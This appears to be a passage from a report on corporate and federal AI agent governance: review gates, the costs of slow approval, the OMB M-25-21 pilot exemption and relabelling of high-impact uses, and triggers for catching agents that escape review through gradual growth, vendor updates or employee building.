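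*The Deployment Wall* doesn't independently support the 5% figure, because its survival rates are illustrative rather than measured. It describes six stages that a project must pass: choosing a model, connecting it to the company's systems, setting up governance, redesigning the work, getting people to use it, and producing value. If about 61% of projects survive each stage, 5% survive all six. The diagram would be just as plausible with 80% surviving each stage, which would leave 26% at the end.

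*Position* (Singh, Bastos and Mulang', 2026) cites another survey, by McKinsey, in which nearly two-thirds of organizations had not yet scaled their AI systems. The figure is a share of organizations, so a company with ten useful agents in one department and none elsewhere could be among the two-thirds.

### What a slow gate costs

Delay does harm even when nothing goes wrong. If the IT agent could reset passwords without approval, the typical wait might fall from 40 minutes to 10. At 1,000 resets a week, employees would wait an extra 4,000 hours in total during an eight-week review, although they would spend some of that time on other work. Technicians would also keep handling approvals, which costs the company more than ordinary wrong resets would.

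The reviewers should therefore focus on rare but serious dangers, such as an impostor getting into the payroll system, rather than on whether the agent's messages are polite enough.

A long review can also outlast the technology. Brookings notes that federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year, and that a pilot may be obsolete before it reaches full scale. If a company takes nine months to approve an agent and the vendor replaces the model after six, the company will approve a version it can no longer buy.

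Uniform rules make this worse. Suppose a company has 40 agents, of which five can change important records and 35 only search or summarize documents, and a full review takes 60 hours. Reviewing all 40 takes 2,400 hours. If the 35 get a four-hour check instead, the total falls to 440 hours, and the other five still get a full review without waiting behind 35 others.

OMB makes a similar distinction in its reporting rules. Agencies can report 20 common uses collectively, such as summarizing reports and prioritizing help desk tickets, unless a use is high-impact. An agent that only sorts tickets fits this list, but one that also resets passwords does not. A company with a list of exempt uses should describe what the agent does, because "help desk agent" could mean either agent.

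Gartner warns that strict rules can also lead staff to build agents in secret. The company then has no record of these agents and doesn't review them at any gate.

### Why pilots stall

*The Deployment Wall* suggests that gates are not the main obstacle, and that removing them would not release many finished agents. It describes a global bank that built a regulatory compliance assistant over a weekend, then spent nine months and about $2 million trying to fit it to employees' access rights and to old, separate databases before abandoning it.

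Without the bank's access rules, the assistant might have shown employees documents they weren't allowed to see, though someone impatient with controls could blame those rules for ending the project. An earlier gate, such as a two-week check of whether the bank could connect the assistant to its access controls, could have revealed the problem before the bank spent most of the money.

Fabricio Costa, who makes this case in the paper, works for HCLTech, a technology services company with an interest in the view that deployment is the hard part. He drew on his own consulting projects, not a random sample, and gives no measured figure for how many projects stop at each stage. Governance is one of his six stages, so he doesn't claim that controls never stop a project.

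*Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that some companies struggled because they had too many agents. The technology services company Kyndryl spent its first year counting agents, then decided that the number didn't show whether they were useful. At the software company Salesforce, senior vice president Andy White said, "We chased too much all at once." The company went from hundreds of agents to a few that it expected to deliver specific benefits.

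The mining company Freeport-McMoRan chose its projects more narrowly. It looked for high-volume work that took a lot of manual effort and depended on data that agents could handle well. One result was an agent system for sales invoices, which are complicated because the price depends on the by-products in each load. The company used the system for one product line for six months, on invoices worth about $500 million, and reported significant savings. It sets specific performance measures for each process and now plans to extend the invoice system to other product lines.

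This sequence is sensible, but the report gives no error rate for the invoices. Lazzaro's examples also come from companies that ranked highly in a *Fortune* survey of AI use, and companies whose agents got stuck in review would be less likely to rank highly. Adobe and Salesforce also sell agents.

Brookings's interviews with federal technologists point to a shortage of skilled staff, procurement and funding problems, and a risk-averse culture. Several people who had expanded a pilot stressed that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. Caution can therefore slow a project even without a formal gate, and a clear gate may help nervous managers by defining what evidence is enough.

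In the inventory, about half of the federal projects not yet in operation rely only on the agency's own staff, compared with 28% of deployed projects. Contractors are involved in the other deployed projects. Brookings suggests that agencies may be able to build a prototype themselves but need a vendor to expand it. However, the same pattern would appear if agencies had simply begun to do more of the work themselves on newer projects.

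The evidence suggests that data, integration and unclear value stop more pilots than formal gates do, but none of these sources includes a count of the causes. A company can count them for its own projects by recording what each one is waiting for. Suppose an agent takes 30 weeks to get from proposal to production, with 17 weeks spent on data access, ten on changes to the agent and three in review. Abolishing the review would save at most 10% of the time. If 15 of the 30 weeks were instead spent waiting for a committee to meet, the company should shorten that wait.

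### The federal exemption for pilots

A tier's name can affect behavior when rules depend on it. The main example is OMB memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health or access to government services.

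For these uses, an agency must test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must also provide human oversight, a way to appeal where appropriate, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the system. A pilot is exempt if it meets four conditions:

1. It is limited in scale and duration.
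2. The agency's chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
3. People who may interact with the AI can choose whether to take part, when possible.
4. The agency applies the usual safeguards where practicable.

These conditions are reasonable for a real pilot, since an agency can't collect evidence from live use before that use begins. But the exemption sets no maximum number of users or months. An agency can also waive a safeguard for a system in full use, but the chief AI officer must renew the waiver every year and publish a summary of it. The memo doesn't explicitly require annual renewal or a published summary for a pilot's certification.

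The reporting rules add to the incentive to keep calling a system a pilot. OMB requires agencies to answer questions about testing, independent review, appeals and other safeguards only for high-impact systems that are fully deployed. Suppose an agency tests a system that recommends which benefit claims to reject, first in one office and then in five. As long as the agency calls this a pilot, it has fewer safeguards to put in place and fewer questions to answer in public.

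The memo still seems to be in force. The White House list of OMB memos, which runs to June 24, 2026, includes it and shows no replacement. The memo's categories were still in use after that date. In August, the Office of Personnel Management advised that some uses of AI in hiring probably don't need the extra scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). In September, an inspector general told the Small Business Administration to classify its high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

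There is no direct evidence that agencies keep the word "pilot" to avoid safeguards, but there is some evidence about the "high-impact" label. Several agencies changed their inventories around the April deadline, some by removing that label from certain uses. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but not as high-impact in 2025, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Agencies classed eight other uses as high-impact in 2025 that they had not classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024.

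Some of those changes may be correct, since the definition had become narrower. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that it can be hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. It would be much easier to tell whether AI is part of the process at all. A company should similarly prefer labels based on facts, such as "can change a payroll record", over labels based on a manager's judgment.

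Agencies may have less reason to call a system a pilot to avoid questions if they can leave required answers blank without consequences. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards, though a missing answer doesn't prove that the agency skipped the work.

OMB could look for permanent pilots with data it already collects, because each entry has a field for the pilot's start date. Anyone with complete data could list every pilot more than a year old and ask why it hasn't ended. A company can go further and have the agent's access expire on a set date unless the risk owner renews it, so that the pilot ends by default.

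### Ways around a gate

An agent can also get past a gate without anyone changing a label. The IT desk's pilot might begin with 100 tickets a week from one department and add another department of the same size every month. After nine months it would handle 1,000 tickets a week, twice the volume planned for limited deployment. Each addition would have looked too small to review. A ticket limit in the software would have forced a decision when the second department joined.

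A company that introduces a gate may also miss older systems by applying it only to new agents. M-25-21 avoids this by covering existing AI too, with a year to comply. The company also needs a rule for software that becomes an agent later. For example, a ticketing program may have only stored tickets when the company bought it, but an update now lets it answer employees and close their requests. The purchasing department won't notice this change because it doesn't involve a new purchase.

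Employees can also build agents themselves, and some employers encourage it. Global Government Forum reports that South Korea's government planned a workshop to teach officials to make their own AI services by "vibe coding", which means describing a program and having an AI model write it. Many workers already have the basic tools. An OMB official said in 2026 that more than three-quarters of the large US federal agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

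Suppose a payroll clerk builds an agent that copies figures from emailed forms into a spreadsheet. At first the clerk checks every line, and the risk is small. Then three colleagues start to use it, someone connects it to the payroll system, and the clerk moves to another job. The agent still runs under the clerk's account, so the logs record its actions under the name of someone who no longer checks its work.

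A company can't review every small tool, but it can define events that bring an agent into the process. M-25-21 requires agencies to plan for reassessing high-impact AI after significant modifications, and to monitor changes in how they use it. For a company, the triggers might look like this:

| Way around the gate | Event that triggers a review | How the company could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot grows gradually | More users or tickets than the approval allows, or the end date | The software stops accepting new work |
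| An older system escapes review | A fixed deadline, a contract renewal or an update that adds actions | A yearly list of systems, and notices from vendors |
| An employee builds an agent | A second user, unattended operation, access to personal data or the ability to change shared records | Login records, model bills and a short registration form |
| The owner leaves | The owner's account closes | The HR system alerts the person who keeps the list of agents |

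When a trigger occurs, the company can sometimes keep the agent running with fewer permissions. It could remove the agent's ability to change records, let it keep reading and drafting, and then put it through the gate that fits its present work. For the payroll agent, this would mean a new owner, its own account and a supervised pilot, even if it has already run for a year. The company can count that year as evidence only if someone recorded the agent's mistakes.

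Detection will miss some agents, so the company also depends on employees to report them. Most employees have little reason to hide an agent if registration takes ten minutes and usually ends with permission to continue, but they will probably keep quiet if it starts a 60-hour review during which they can't use the agent.
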